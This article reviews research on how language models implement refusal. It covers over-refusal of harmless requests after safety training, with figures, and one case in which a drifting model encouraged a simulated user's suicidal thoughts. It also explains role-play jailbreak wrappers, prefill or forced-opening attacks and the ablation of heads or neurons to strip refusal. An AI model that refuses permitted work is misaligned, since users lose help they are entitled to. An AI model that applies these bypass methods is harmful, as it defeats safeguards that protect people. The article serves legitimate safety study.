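total = (error in producing refusals with only the selected neurons on) + (error in producing harmful answers with only the other neurons on) + (penalty for selecting many neurons)

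After 50 updates on 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, the optimiser had selected under 1% of the neurons. The models refused all 50 harmful prompts from another dataset when only those neurons were on, and none when only the other neurons were on. Attention heads stayed on throughout, so the "isolated" circuit was still working with a large part of the model.

Yu and colleagues also switched off the selected neurons and measured how often the models gave harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.

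| Model | Harmful answers, intact | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 91% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42% | 88% | 35% |

Harmful answers roughly doubled in Llama and Mistral and nearly tripled in Qwen. The result is clearest in Llama, where the random neurons made almost no difference. In Qwen, the random neurons accounted for more than half of the increase, so much of the effect may be general disruption. Yu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Mistral because the base model didn't reliably follow the instruction format, so the Mistral row isn't evidence about base models. They appear to have used the same version for the 16% figure, since their recorded settings for the search list only that version.

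They also repeated the search independently on a single version of Llama. The circuits overlapped by only 26% on average, measured as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 10,000 neurons with that overlap would share about 4,100, whereas two random selections of the same size would share about 100. The overlap is therefore far above chance, but the searches didn't converge on one circuit. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly, and suggest that the shared neurons may serve basic language abilities. Redundancy is possible, since circuits with different components can do the same job, as *S^3martCirc* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

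The low overlap could also be because the optimiser built the circuits rather than found them. Choosing which parts of a network to keep is a kind of training. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) traces this line of research to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that even a randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that can match the whole. With a million switches and only 100 prompts, an optimiser might assemble a network that refuses from neurons that do something else in the intact model.

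The objective makes it harder to rule out that the optimiser created the behaviour, because it directly rewarded both reported effects. The optimiser chose neurons that would produce refusals on their own and whose removal would lead to harmful answers. The isolated circuit also refused every request, while the intact models refused at most half. The other neurons may normally suppress the circuit's refusals, but this difference is also what one would expect if the optimiser had created the behaviour.

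Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the isolated circuit also refuses harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe. The search used only harmful prompts, so a selection of neurons that produced a refusal to any input would have scored perfectly. They later measured refusals of harmless requests, but in whole models after further training.

Some evidence supports the method. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) used a related method on two small models compiled from known programs and recovered the true circuits exactly. But that paper looked for circuits that were faithful to the full model, and the SafeEvo circuit clearly isn't, because it refuses far more often. *MechRL* (2026), another method of finding circuits, checks for specificity as well as necessity. Yu and colleagues tested necessity by switching neurons off, but they didn't test specificity, which a test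 on harmless requests would have covered.

A further experiment suggests that the selected neurons have some special connection with refusal. Yu and colleagues gave the models safety training that could change only those neurons, then compared this with training an equal number of random ones. Before training, attack success on HarmBench was 34% to 50%. Afterward, the average over four runs was 5% with the selected neurons and 20% with random ones in Llama, 11% and 20% in Qwen, and 5% and 13% in Mistral. Training the selected neurons worked better, but training random ones also worked fairly well. Training can apparently build refusal from almost any small set of neurons, so it is hard to say that refusal has one natural location.

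### How many components does refusal depend on?

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) provides some of the best support for the idea that refusal depends on few components. Huang, Zhang and colleagues studied four chat models with about 800 to 1,000 attention heads each. For each of 50 harmful prompts, they measured how much every head's output at the last token contributed along the refusal direction, then switched off the heads that contributed most. Switching off a moderate number greatly increased harmful answers. With 50 heads off, about 5% of its total, Llama 3 gave detailed answers to requests it had refused.

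But removing more heads didn't keep making the model more willing. With around 200 removed, replies became very short or incoherent. In an older Qwen model, the share of replies that began with an apology for not understanding the question rose from none at 50 heads to 46% at 200. Huang and colleagues attribute these apologies to confusion, not a recovery of safety.

They also compared plain harmful prompts with several automated jailbreaks. In Llama 2, the eight most important heads contributed less along the refusal direction when the prompt included a jailbreak. Different attacks weakened different heads, and one attack increased one head's contribution while lowering the total.

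This concentration seems to result from how developers train models. Huang and colleagues trained the four models further on refusals while randomly switching off half the attention heads at each step, which forced the models to spread refusal over more heads. Harmful answers then increased much more slowly as the researchers removed heads. Under four jailbreak methods, the original models gave harmful answers 38% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 21% for the retrained models. Refusals of harmless requests hardly changed. The original models had no extra refusal training, though, so part of the improvement may come from that training rather than from switching off heads.

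*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three base models. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good replies. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds written reasoning about whether each request is safe to the training examples. ORPO trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The table shows the attack success rate on two sets of harmful prompts, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, as judged by a safety classifier. It also shows the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that each model refused.

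| Model and training | WildJailbreak success | StrongREJECT success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
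| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success in all three models, but it also made each refuse about a third of the harmless requests. Llama did worse on both measures with plain fine-tuning, refusing 60% of harmless requests and complying with 48% of the WildJailbreak prompts. ORPO's lead may be partly due to its training data. It needs pairs of replies, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of about 11,000 prompts, while the other two methods shared a set of 20,000 that was mostly ordinary instructions.

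To find where the models compute refusal, Nguyen and colleagues swapped internal states within 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The swaps affected refusal most in late layers in all nine trained models, but the components responsible varied. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect after plain fine-tuning, and it worked against refusal. After fine-tuning with reasoning, a single late MLP dominated, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, plain fine-tuning and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly across the tested late components, while fine-tuning with reasoning concentrated it in a few MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs accounted for most of the effect under every training method.

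So refusal sometimes depends on a few components, but which ones, and how few, varies with the model and its training. A critical attention head found in one model may have no equivalent in another. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to adjust refusal by steering a single head, but this failed in the models they tested. In the fine-tuned Gemma, other heads seemed to compensate, and in Llama the replies broke down into repetition.

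The thin-layer theory also predicts that refusal is separate from the model's other abilities. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by pushing hidden states along the refusal direction while the models answered general-knowledge questions. Gemma's accuracy barely changed. In the version of Llama with plain fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 35.5% to zero, and it also collapsed in the versions trained in the other two ways. Llama had started only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, so its knowledge may have been unusually fragile. Removing refusal can leave dangerous abilities in place. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* found that, once researchers had stripped the safeguards from Llama 3 models, the larger models had more dangerous abilities.

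These results come from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and even the basic measurements are somewhat noisy. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one of their Gemma models twice with the same settings, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

### Does refusal control only the first words?

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea that safety training mainly affects the start of a reply, calling it "shallow safety alignment". Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers therefore started base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue. The share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2% in the Llama 2 base model and from 85% to 1% in Gemma. Base models already tend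 to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training could prevent many harmful replies just by changing the opening words.

To check whether it had done so, they took existing harmful answers and compared the predictions of the chat and base models at every token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) × log( p(w) / q(w) )

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to w as the next token, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero if p and q are identical. If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.1, that token contributes 0.9 × log 9, or about 2, to D. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

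Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies rarely begin a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In training based on ratings, a model that always refuses immediately never produces the beginning of a harmful answer, so it gets no practice at stopping partway. This weakness helps explain why forced openings work.

Later work shows that refusal doesn't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard training method with one that presents its examples in stages. In a test on 200 unsafe replies, the staged method lowered the probability of the tokens between positions 20 and 100 by 2.7 times as much as the standard method did. Models trained with the staged method were also harder to attack with forced openings.

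A model can also represent harm long after the first few words of its reply, even when it continues to answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. Probes on those tokens could separate harmful replies from harmless ones, and did so better when the tokens were inserted later. Probes on the reply's own tokens did much worse. When refusal is shallow, then, the model may still have the information that its reply is harmful but not use it while it continues writing.

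Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, can fail at a different point, just before the answer begins. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict from a hidden state whether a model would refuse, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. In several models with weak safety training, the predicted chance of refusal rose and then stayed about as high as in safer models. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where fixed text closes the reasoning. Models with better safety records had little or no drop.

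The probe may partly measure whether the topic is harmful rather than whether the model will refuse, because Yin and colleagues trained it on refused harmful requests and answered ordinary ones. But they also identified attention heads that lowered the score at the drop. Switching off the 3% of heads with the strongest effect reduced attack success to below 10%, from about 30% on plain harmful requests in two of the models. This suggests that the heads suppress refusal, although Yin and colleagues warn that such changes can damage other abilities and that models can compensate for missing components.

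In these models, the refusal signal lasts through the reasoning and disappears just before the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training affects only the opening words. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common, so the reasoning itself seems to help suppress the signal.

Yin and colleagues then selected 700 training examples with especially large drops. Training on these reduced attack success on plain harmful requests from about 32% to between 3% and 5%, nearly as much as training on the full set of about 40,000 did. They take this as a sign that the models could already recognise harm and needed only a small repair. But the result may only show that models learn to refuse from very few examples, as other experiments have found.

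### Why refusal spreads to harmless requests

After safety training, models often start refusing harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. This should not happen if the training simply added a part that recognised harm. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain these refusals through learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's response to another.

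Training on a refusal changes the model's parameters in whatever way makes that refusal more likely. Other prompts depend on the same parameters, so their replies change too. In simplified form, for a harmful training prompt x and another prompt x′,

change in log P(refusal | x′) ≈ η × g(x′) · g(x)

where η is the size of the training step and g(x) lists how strongly each parameter affects the log probability of refusing x. Suppose a model had only two parameters, and g was (3, 4) for a request to kill a person. Training on that request would raise its own log probability of refusal by 25η. If g was (4, 3) for the Python question, the same step would raise that by 24η, almost as much. A recipe request with g equal to (4, −3) wouldn't change at all.

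Lu and colleagues estimated this kind of similarity in a real model, looking only at the first token of the reply. It was high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes throughout safety training, so standard refusal training kept pushing both groups in the same direction. Even for ordinary requests, the probability of refusal reached about 10% in a small Qwen model during the early and middle stages of training, though the model usually still answered.

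If similarity causes the problem, reducing it before safety training should help. Lu and colleagues first trained models to represent harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes differently in a middle layer, then gave them the usual refusal training. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless look-alikes that they hadn't used in training, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71% of requests instead of 34%, and Llama 3 8B answered 85% instead of 59%. Their safety scores fell by only one or two percentage points. Performance on general knowledge also fell somewhat, with Llama's accuracy on one science benchmark dropping from 45% to 39%.

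The wording of refusals in safety training also affects how often a model answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason that followed, then trained base models on the whole refusal or only one part. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of these harmless requests after training on whole refusals, 48% after training on the stock statements and 71% after training on the reasons. Moving the stock statement to the end of the whole refusal raised the rate from 39% to 60%.

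Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusal statements encourage a model to associate refusal with alarming words. The same statement can follow any harmful request, so a model can learn when to produce it from vocabulary alone, whereas a reason for refusing usually has to mention what is wrong with the particular request. Leaving out the stock statement had little effect on safety. Without it, Llama complied with 6% of one set of harmful requests instead of 2%, and average attack success on four tougher benchmarks was 20% instead of 21%.

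## Role-play and fictional scenarios

Many jailbreaks ask a model to play a character, or they place a harmful request inside a story. Attackers give two explanations for why this works. Some think the model takes on a character who doesn't share its rules, which is what the DAN prompt is supposed to make it do. Others think the model mistakes the request for harmless fiction and treats it as it might treat a novelist's question about a plot.

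Both explanations predict that the model will refuse less often, but they differ on whether its hidden states will still mark the request as harmful. If the model complies because it is playing a character, this harm signal should remain, since a villain can know that an act is harmful and do it anyway. The persona should then take effect somewhere between recognising the harm and refusing. If the model instead processes the request as help with a story, the harm signal should weaken.

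### What happens to the harm signal

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured the signal in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They took 920 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, another standard test set, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, on the same topic and in the same grammatical form. They then placed the requests inside four "wrappers", fixed role-play texts that present a request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise or a historical case study.

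Depending on the model and test set, the models refused 41% to 99% of the harmful requests when asked plainly, and 0% to 10% when the requests were inside the wrappers. The lowest rates for plain requests are probably underestimates. For three of the models, refusals were counted by searching for stock phrases, and Gemma's refusal rate on plain AdvBench requests was 53% by this method. When language models judged a separate set of Gemma's replies, the rate was 99%.

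To measure the harm signal, Chowdhury and colleagues compared two differences between average hidden states:

r = (mean for plain harmful requests) − (mean for plain harmless requests)

d = (mean for wrapped harmful requests) − (mean for wrapped harmless requests)

score = (d · r) / (r · r)

The score is 1 if the wrapper leaves the original difference intact and 0 if none of it remains along the original direction. They call the score harmfulness retention when they calculate it over the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when they calculate it over the special tokens that open the model's turn.

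Suppose again that hidden states had only two numbers. At the request, r is (2, 1) and d is (2, 0), so harmfulness retention is 4 / 5 = 0.8. At the start of the reply, r is (4, 3) and d is (0, 1), so refusal transfer is 3 / 25 = 0.12. Refusal transfer is low because d is a fifth as long as r and points in a somewhat different direction.

The real scores were close to these. The table gives averages on AdvBench over the last quarter of each model's layers, for requests that the model had refused when asked plainly. It separates cases where the wrapper ended the refusal from cases where the model still refused. Qwen3 never refused a wrapped request, so it has no scores for continued refusal.

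| Model | Request, refusal ended | Request, still refused | Reply start, refusal ended | Reply start, still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

The score at the request was about the same whether or not the jailbreak worked, but at the start of the reply it was less than half as high when the jailbreak worked as when it failed. The same pattern appeared with HarmBench, in Llama 3.1 70B with one wrapper, and in three of the smaller models with automatically generated role-play prompts. The result fits what Zhao and colleagues found at these two positions.

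This is evidence against the idea that the model mistakes the request for fiction. The persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request, so the hidden states at the request could already reflect them. Even so, the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones at that point.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the wrappers' output instructions come after the request, so they couldn't have changed the hidden states at the request itself. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture therefore guarantees part of the high score. Second, the score compares wrapped harmful requests with wrapped harmless ones, so it wouldn't detect a wrapper that made every request look less harmful by the same amount. The models could still distinguish the two kinds of request, but they may have represented the harmful ones as less harmful than they did without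 the wrapper.

Only the plain prompts included a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, so the comparison mixes the effect of role-play with the effect of removing that message. This problem doesn't affect Gemma, whose format has no system messages, and Gemma showed the same pattern as the other models.

### Which part of the prompt matters

Chowdhury and colleagues then divided each wrapper into three parts. The persona gives the model an identity and an assignment, the scenario places the request in a situation, and the output instructions set the task, the rules and the answer's format. They tested all eight combinations on 457 of the requests, using the same system-message setting. The table averages the results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 over both test sets and all four wrappers. "Harmful help" means a judge found concrete assistance with something harmful. Some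 replies were neither harmful help nor refusals.

| Parts around the request | Harmful help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Output instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and output instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and output instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

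No part of the prompts had much effect on its own. The scenario and output instructions were the most effective pair, and adding the persona to them raised the rate of harmful help by only 12.4 percentage points across all four models. Removing the persona raised refusal only from 4% to 24%, whereas it should have restored most of the refusals if the prompts worked by making the model take on a persona without its rules.

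The 12.4 points understate the persona's contribution, because there was less left to gain once the other two parts were in place. In the three-model results, adding the persona gained 31 points when only the scenario was present and 25 when only the output instructions were. A fairer estimate averages each part's effect over every possible order of adding the three. By this estimate, the persona accounts for about 15 of the 66 points between the plain request and the full wrapper, the scenario for 24 and the output instructions for 27.

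The persona's effect is also the least certain of the three. The judge marked about 16% of its verdicts as uncertain. If all the uncertain and in-between verdicts were wrong in the least favourable way, the persona's 12.4-point increase could become a reduction. The scenario and output instructions would each still increase harmful help when added to the other.

A more serious limitation is that the wrappers cast the model as respectable professionals (a threat analyst, an intelligence colonel, a red-team operator and a security historian), who would probably share most of the model's rules. The experiment shows that role-play jailbreaks can work without a lawless character, but it didn't test what a lawless character would add.

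### Restoring refusal

If the shrunken difference at the start of the reply helps cause the jailbreak, restoring it should bring back refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part, r − d, to the hidden states of the tokens that open the model's turn. With the best layer and strength, Llama again refused every request in all four wrappers, and refusal returned to between 71% and 100% in Gemma and Qwen 2.5. The results in Qwen3 were inconsistent. On AdvBench, the repair restored all refusals in the historical wrapper and almost none in the military one. These are best-case results because the researchers calculated the repair from the same requests they tested it on.

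They also tried to undo one part of the wrapper at a time by shifting the hidden states at the start of the reply towards their average in prompts without that part. They tested this on requests they hadn't used to calculate the shift. In wrappers without a persona, undoing the scenario cut harmful help by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model, and undoing the output instructions cut it by 11 to 35. Undoing the persona in the full wrapper had little effect except in Gemma, where it cut harmful help by 16 points. Undoing the scenario also worked less well in the full wrapper, except in Gemma, so the persona result may be weak partly because the parts of a full wrapper are generally harder to undo.

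These changes also made the models refuse harmless requests. Undoing the scenario raised such refusals by 33 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. The shift evidently affects refusal, but it doesn't restore the models' ability to decide which requests to refuse.

The researchers also made a narrower change in Llama, replacing the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with outputs from a run without the scenario. This looked more selective, because harmful help fell by 56 points while refusal of harmless requests hardly changed. But even before the change, the judge had found useful help in only 14% of Llama's replies to the harmless requests, so there was little useful help to lose.

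In the same test, the judge also found harmful content in 31% of Llama's replies to the *harmless* requests when the scenario and output instructions were in place. Chowdhury and colleagues can't say whether these replies were actually harmful or the judge misread defensive material. If they were harmful, this suggests another reason why the difference between harmful and harmless requests shrinks at the start of the reply. A wrapper that requires a detailed report on an attack may call for much the same document whichever request is inserted.

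The researchers also looked for a pathway through the model but didn't find one. The three heads seemed to respond to whether the prompt asked for instructions or for an analysis, but swapping their outputs between differently worded requests for an analysis also changed harmful help by as much as 25 points. The heads' effects didn't depend on any later component more than on control components. "Safety relay" therefore names a proposed link between recognising harm and refusing, and nobody has yet traced how that link works.

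### Heroes and villains

*Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 characters in four groups: moral paragons, flawed but good characters, egoists and villains. Each character received five harmful tasks that suited it, either in the original wording or rewritten as a scene. The tasks already contained persuasive language, so they often succeeded even without a character. The table shows attack success rates for two of the eight models, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

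| Character | Qwen3 32B, original task | Qwen3 32B, scene | DeepSeek V3.2, original task | DeepSeek V3.2, scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | – | 46% | – |
| Moral paragons | 40% | 16% | 14% | 16% |
| Flawed but good | 40% | 27% | 21% | 27% |
| Egoists | 77% | 84% | 70% | 78% |
| Villains | 90% | 86% | 75% | 84% |

This is the best behavioural evidence that the character matters. The prompts for heroes and villains have the same structure, so neither prompt length nor role-play itself can explain the gap between them. A heroic persona made the models safer than no persona, which a theory about fiction in general wouldn't predict. The largest drop in safety came between flawed heroes and egoists, so a character willing to break rules for its own benefit could make the models less safe without being malicious.

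The villains' tasks may have been more likely to get answers than the heroes' tasks, so Qin and colleagues swapped them in Qwen3 32B. The model still complied much less often when playing heroes, with 27% of their own tasks and 18% of the villains'. When playing villains, it complied with 59% of either set. That is no higher than the 60% success rate for the same tasks without a character, though the researchers advise against merging these checks with their main results. The swap confirms that the model complies less as a hero than as a villain, but leaves some doubt about whether playing a villain makes it less safe than having no character.

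Qin and colleagues also examined the reasoning that four models wrote before answering as villains in the rewritten scenes. The models noted in their reasoning that the request was harmful in 54% to 93% of cases. Given each model's rates of noted risk and attack success, the model must have noted the risk and then complied in at least 60% of the successful attacks on Qwen3 32B, 57% of those on DeepSeek V3.2 and 38% of those on Qwen3 8B. The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, noted the risk most often and almost never complied, so noticing harm can lead to a refusal even in role-play.

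The models' stated reasons also suggest that playing a character matters more than the fictional setting. In the three models that usually complied, about 90% or more of the reasoning was that the model had to comply to stay true to its character. Across all four models, an average of only 4.5% of the reasoning was that the harm was irrelevant because the scene was fictional.

Qin and colleagues point out that written reasoning is not a measurement of hidden states. A second judge that saw only the reasoning was right 93.5% of the time about whether the model would comply, so the reasoning carries information about the decision. But a model told to play a part may mention the part in its reasoning even if something else caused it to comply. Still, two different methods, one based on hidden states and the other on written reasoning, suggest that models often register the harm in role-play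 and answer anyway.

A model can stay in character and still refuse a harmful request. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 180 examples in which characters refuse for reasons of their own, such as a thief's professional pride. After training, attack success on new cases fell from 26% to 9%, and the model stayed in character slightly better.

### Drift from the Assistant

If a persona weakens refusal by moving the model away from its usual character, that movement should be measurable. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the hidden states over each role's replies to get one point per role. In all three models, the points differed mainly in how closely the role resembled the default Assistant, the helpful character that developers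 train chat models to play. The Assistant Axis is the average hidden state for the default Assistant minus the average for the other roles.

A test of the axis used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a persona likely to comply. The models gave harmful replies to 65% to 88% of these, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Pushing the hidden states towards the Assistant end of the axis made harmful replies much rarer, and the models mostly gave harmless answers instead of refusing.

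A constant push also affects replies that don't need it, so Lu and colleagues developed a gentler method called activation capping:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the hidden state, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest allowed position along the axis. If τ is 5, the formula moves a hidden state at position 2 up to 5 and leaves one at position 7 unchanged. Applying this to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold τ using these same tests, so the method may do somewhat worse elsewhere.

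This is the strongest evidence from inside models for the persona theory, because reversing the move away from the Assistant prevented many of the jailbreaks, though about 40% of the harmful replies remained. The default Assistant is harmless, so pushing a model towards it probably adds general harmlessness along with the character's other traits, and this may explain part of the effect.

Distance from the Assistant is also a fairly weak predictor of harm. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies close to the Assistant were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons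 gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant therefore seems to make harmful answers possible, and the new character then affects whether Qwen gives them.

The change of character can also be short-lived. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its position moved well away from the Assistant, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the position returned to the normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs. In longer simulated conversations, the user's latest message predicted the model's position well but only weakly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

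Models also drifted without being attacked, mainly in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, its response identified them as signs of serious distress.

Other work suggests that models don't completely become their characters. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the features active in Gemma 3 4B when it answered as itself (the Assistant), played a persona or wrote a story. The personas shared many features with the Assistant, including some that produce the Assistant's typical behaviour, while characters in stories shared very few. The study used four harmless personas, among them a teacher and a dog, so it doesn't show whether a villain would share as many. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models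 play characters less convincingly the less moral the characters are, though it didn't look inside the models.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also describes a feature that seems specific to villains and makes a model talk like a comically evil character when researchers turn it up. The feature responded more strongly to a persona jailbreak than to a harmless prompt 96% of the time, and more strongly than to another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. It may simply detect descriptions of evil characters. The paper also notes that some jailbreaks work differently, such as those that present a request as historical research or help with a novel.

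That difference may explain why the evidence about personas seems to conflict. The wrappers in the safety-relay study resemble the research kind of jailbreak, and their characters were probably always close to the Assistant. In two of the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, "analyst" was one of the five most Assistant-like roles. Casting the model as a threat analyst would then cause little drift, so the prompt's effect would have to come from its scenario and output instructions, as Chowdhury and colleagues found. Villain prompts, however, can change the character itself. To confirm this, researchers would need to repeat the eight-way test with villains and measure each prompt's position on the Assistant Axis.

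## Forced openings and the idea of competing objectives

Some jailbreaks make the model's reply begin with agreement, and the model continues from there. An attacker who can only send messages has to ask the model to begin that way. Someone who runs an open model can write the opening directly into the model's turn, which researchers call prefilling.

Attackers say that pretraining gives the model a tendency to continue text, safety training gives it a tendency to refuse, and the first outweighs the second once the answer has begun agreeably. In the version by Wei and colleagues, the model first has to obey an instruction to begin that way. Prefilling supplies the opening directly, so it isolates the effect of the opening words. Most of the evidence from inside models comes from prefilling.

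### How well forced openings still work

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 open models. Their main set had 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They tried five wordings of each opening and counted the attack as successful if two judge models both rated any of the replies as strong help. On five of six large recent models, the most effective kind of opening succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests. The sixth, a Qwen3 reasoning model, resisted better, but at least one of the 23 kinds succeeded on 75% of requests. Larger models within a family were generally no safer than smaller ones.

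Openings that only expressed agreement succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.1% for those that agreed and named the topic of the request. The difference makes more sense if the opening works by establishing what kind of text comes next. If agreeing were enough to switch off refusal, both kinds of opening should have succeeded about equally often.

Struppek and colleagues placed the forced opening at the start of the reasoning in several reasoning models. The harmful material then appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the models often refused once the reasoning ended. The opening seems to have influenced these models less once they began to answer.

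Some developers now block prefilled replies. Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept them, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes from Agno, a software company whose product connects to those models. Models that do accept a prefilled reply may still depart from it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that, on harmless questions about preferences, recent frontier models often returned to their usual answer, whether or not they detected the inserted text.

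### The harm signal under a forced opening

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) looked for where a forced opening defeats refusal. Kwon trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the prompt, then prefilled the same models' replies with a short agreeable phrase. On the probe's scale of 0 to 1, harmless requests averaged 0.04 to 0.12 in the four smallest models.

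| Model | Refusal, plain request | Refusal, forced opening | Average harm score of answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| Phi-3 mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98% | 24% | – |
| Phi-3 medium 14B | 100% | 15% | 0.96 |

Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, but also checked what the models had written. Of 48 replies without a refusal phrase from the smallest Qwen model, 45 were harmful and two were evasive.

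The forced opening comes after the request, so, as Kwon points out, the hidden states at the request are exactly the same with or without it. The opening therefore could not have changed the high scores in the last column, and they are not evidence that it leaves the model's recognition of harm intact.

The same reasoning applies to refusal. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused every one of these requests when asked plainly, so it was on course to refuse each of them when the forced opening took over. One prediction of the theory is that the model represents the harm and begins to produce a refusal signal. Because this is true of prefilling almost by definition, only what happens after the forced opening can test the theory.

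The scores rule out the possibility that the models answered only requests that registered internally as mild. This is weak evidence, though, because the models answered nearly everything under the full opening. With a less committal opening, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. A randomly chosen refused request had a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Request length and the number of alarming words predicted the outcome no better than chance. These results fit the idea that the harm signal competes with the opening and sometimes leads to a refusal, but the sample is small and Kwon didn't hold the topic or severity of the requests fixed.

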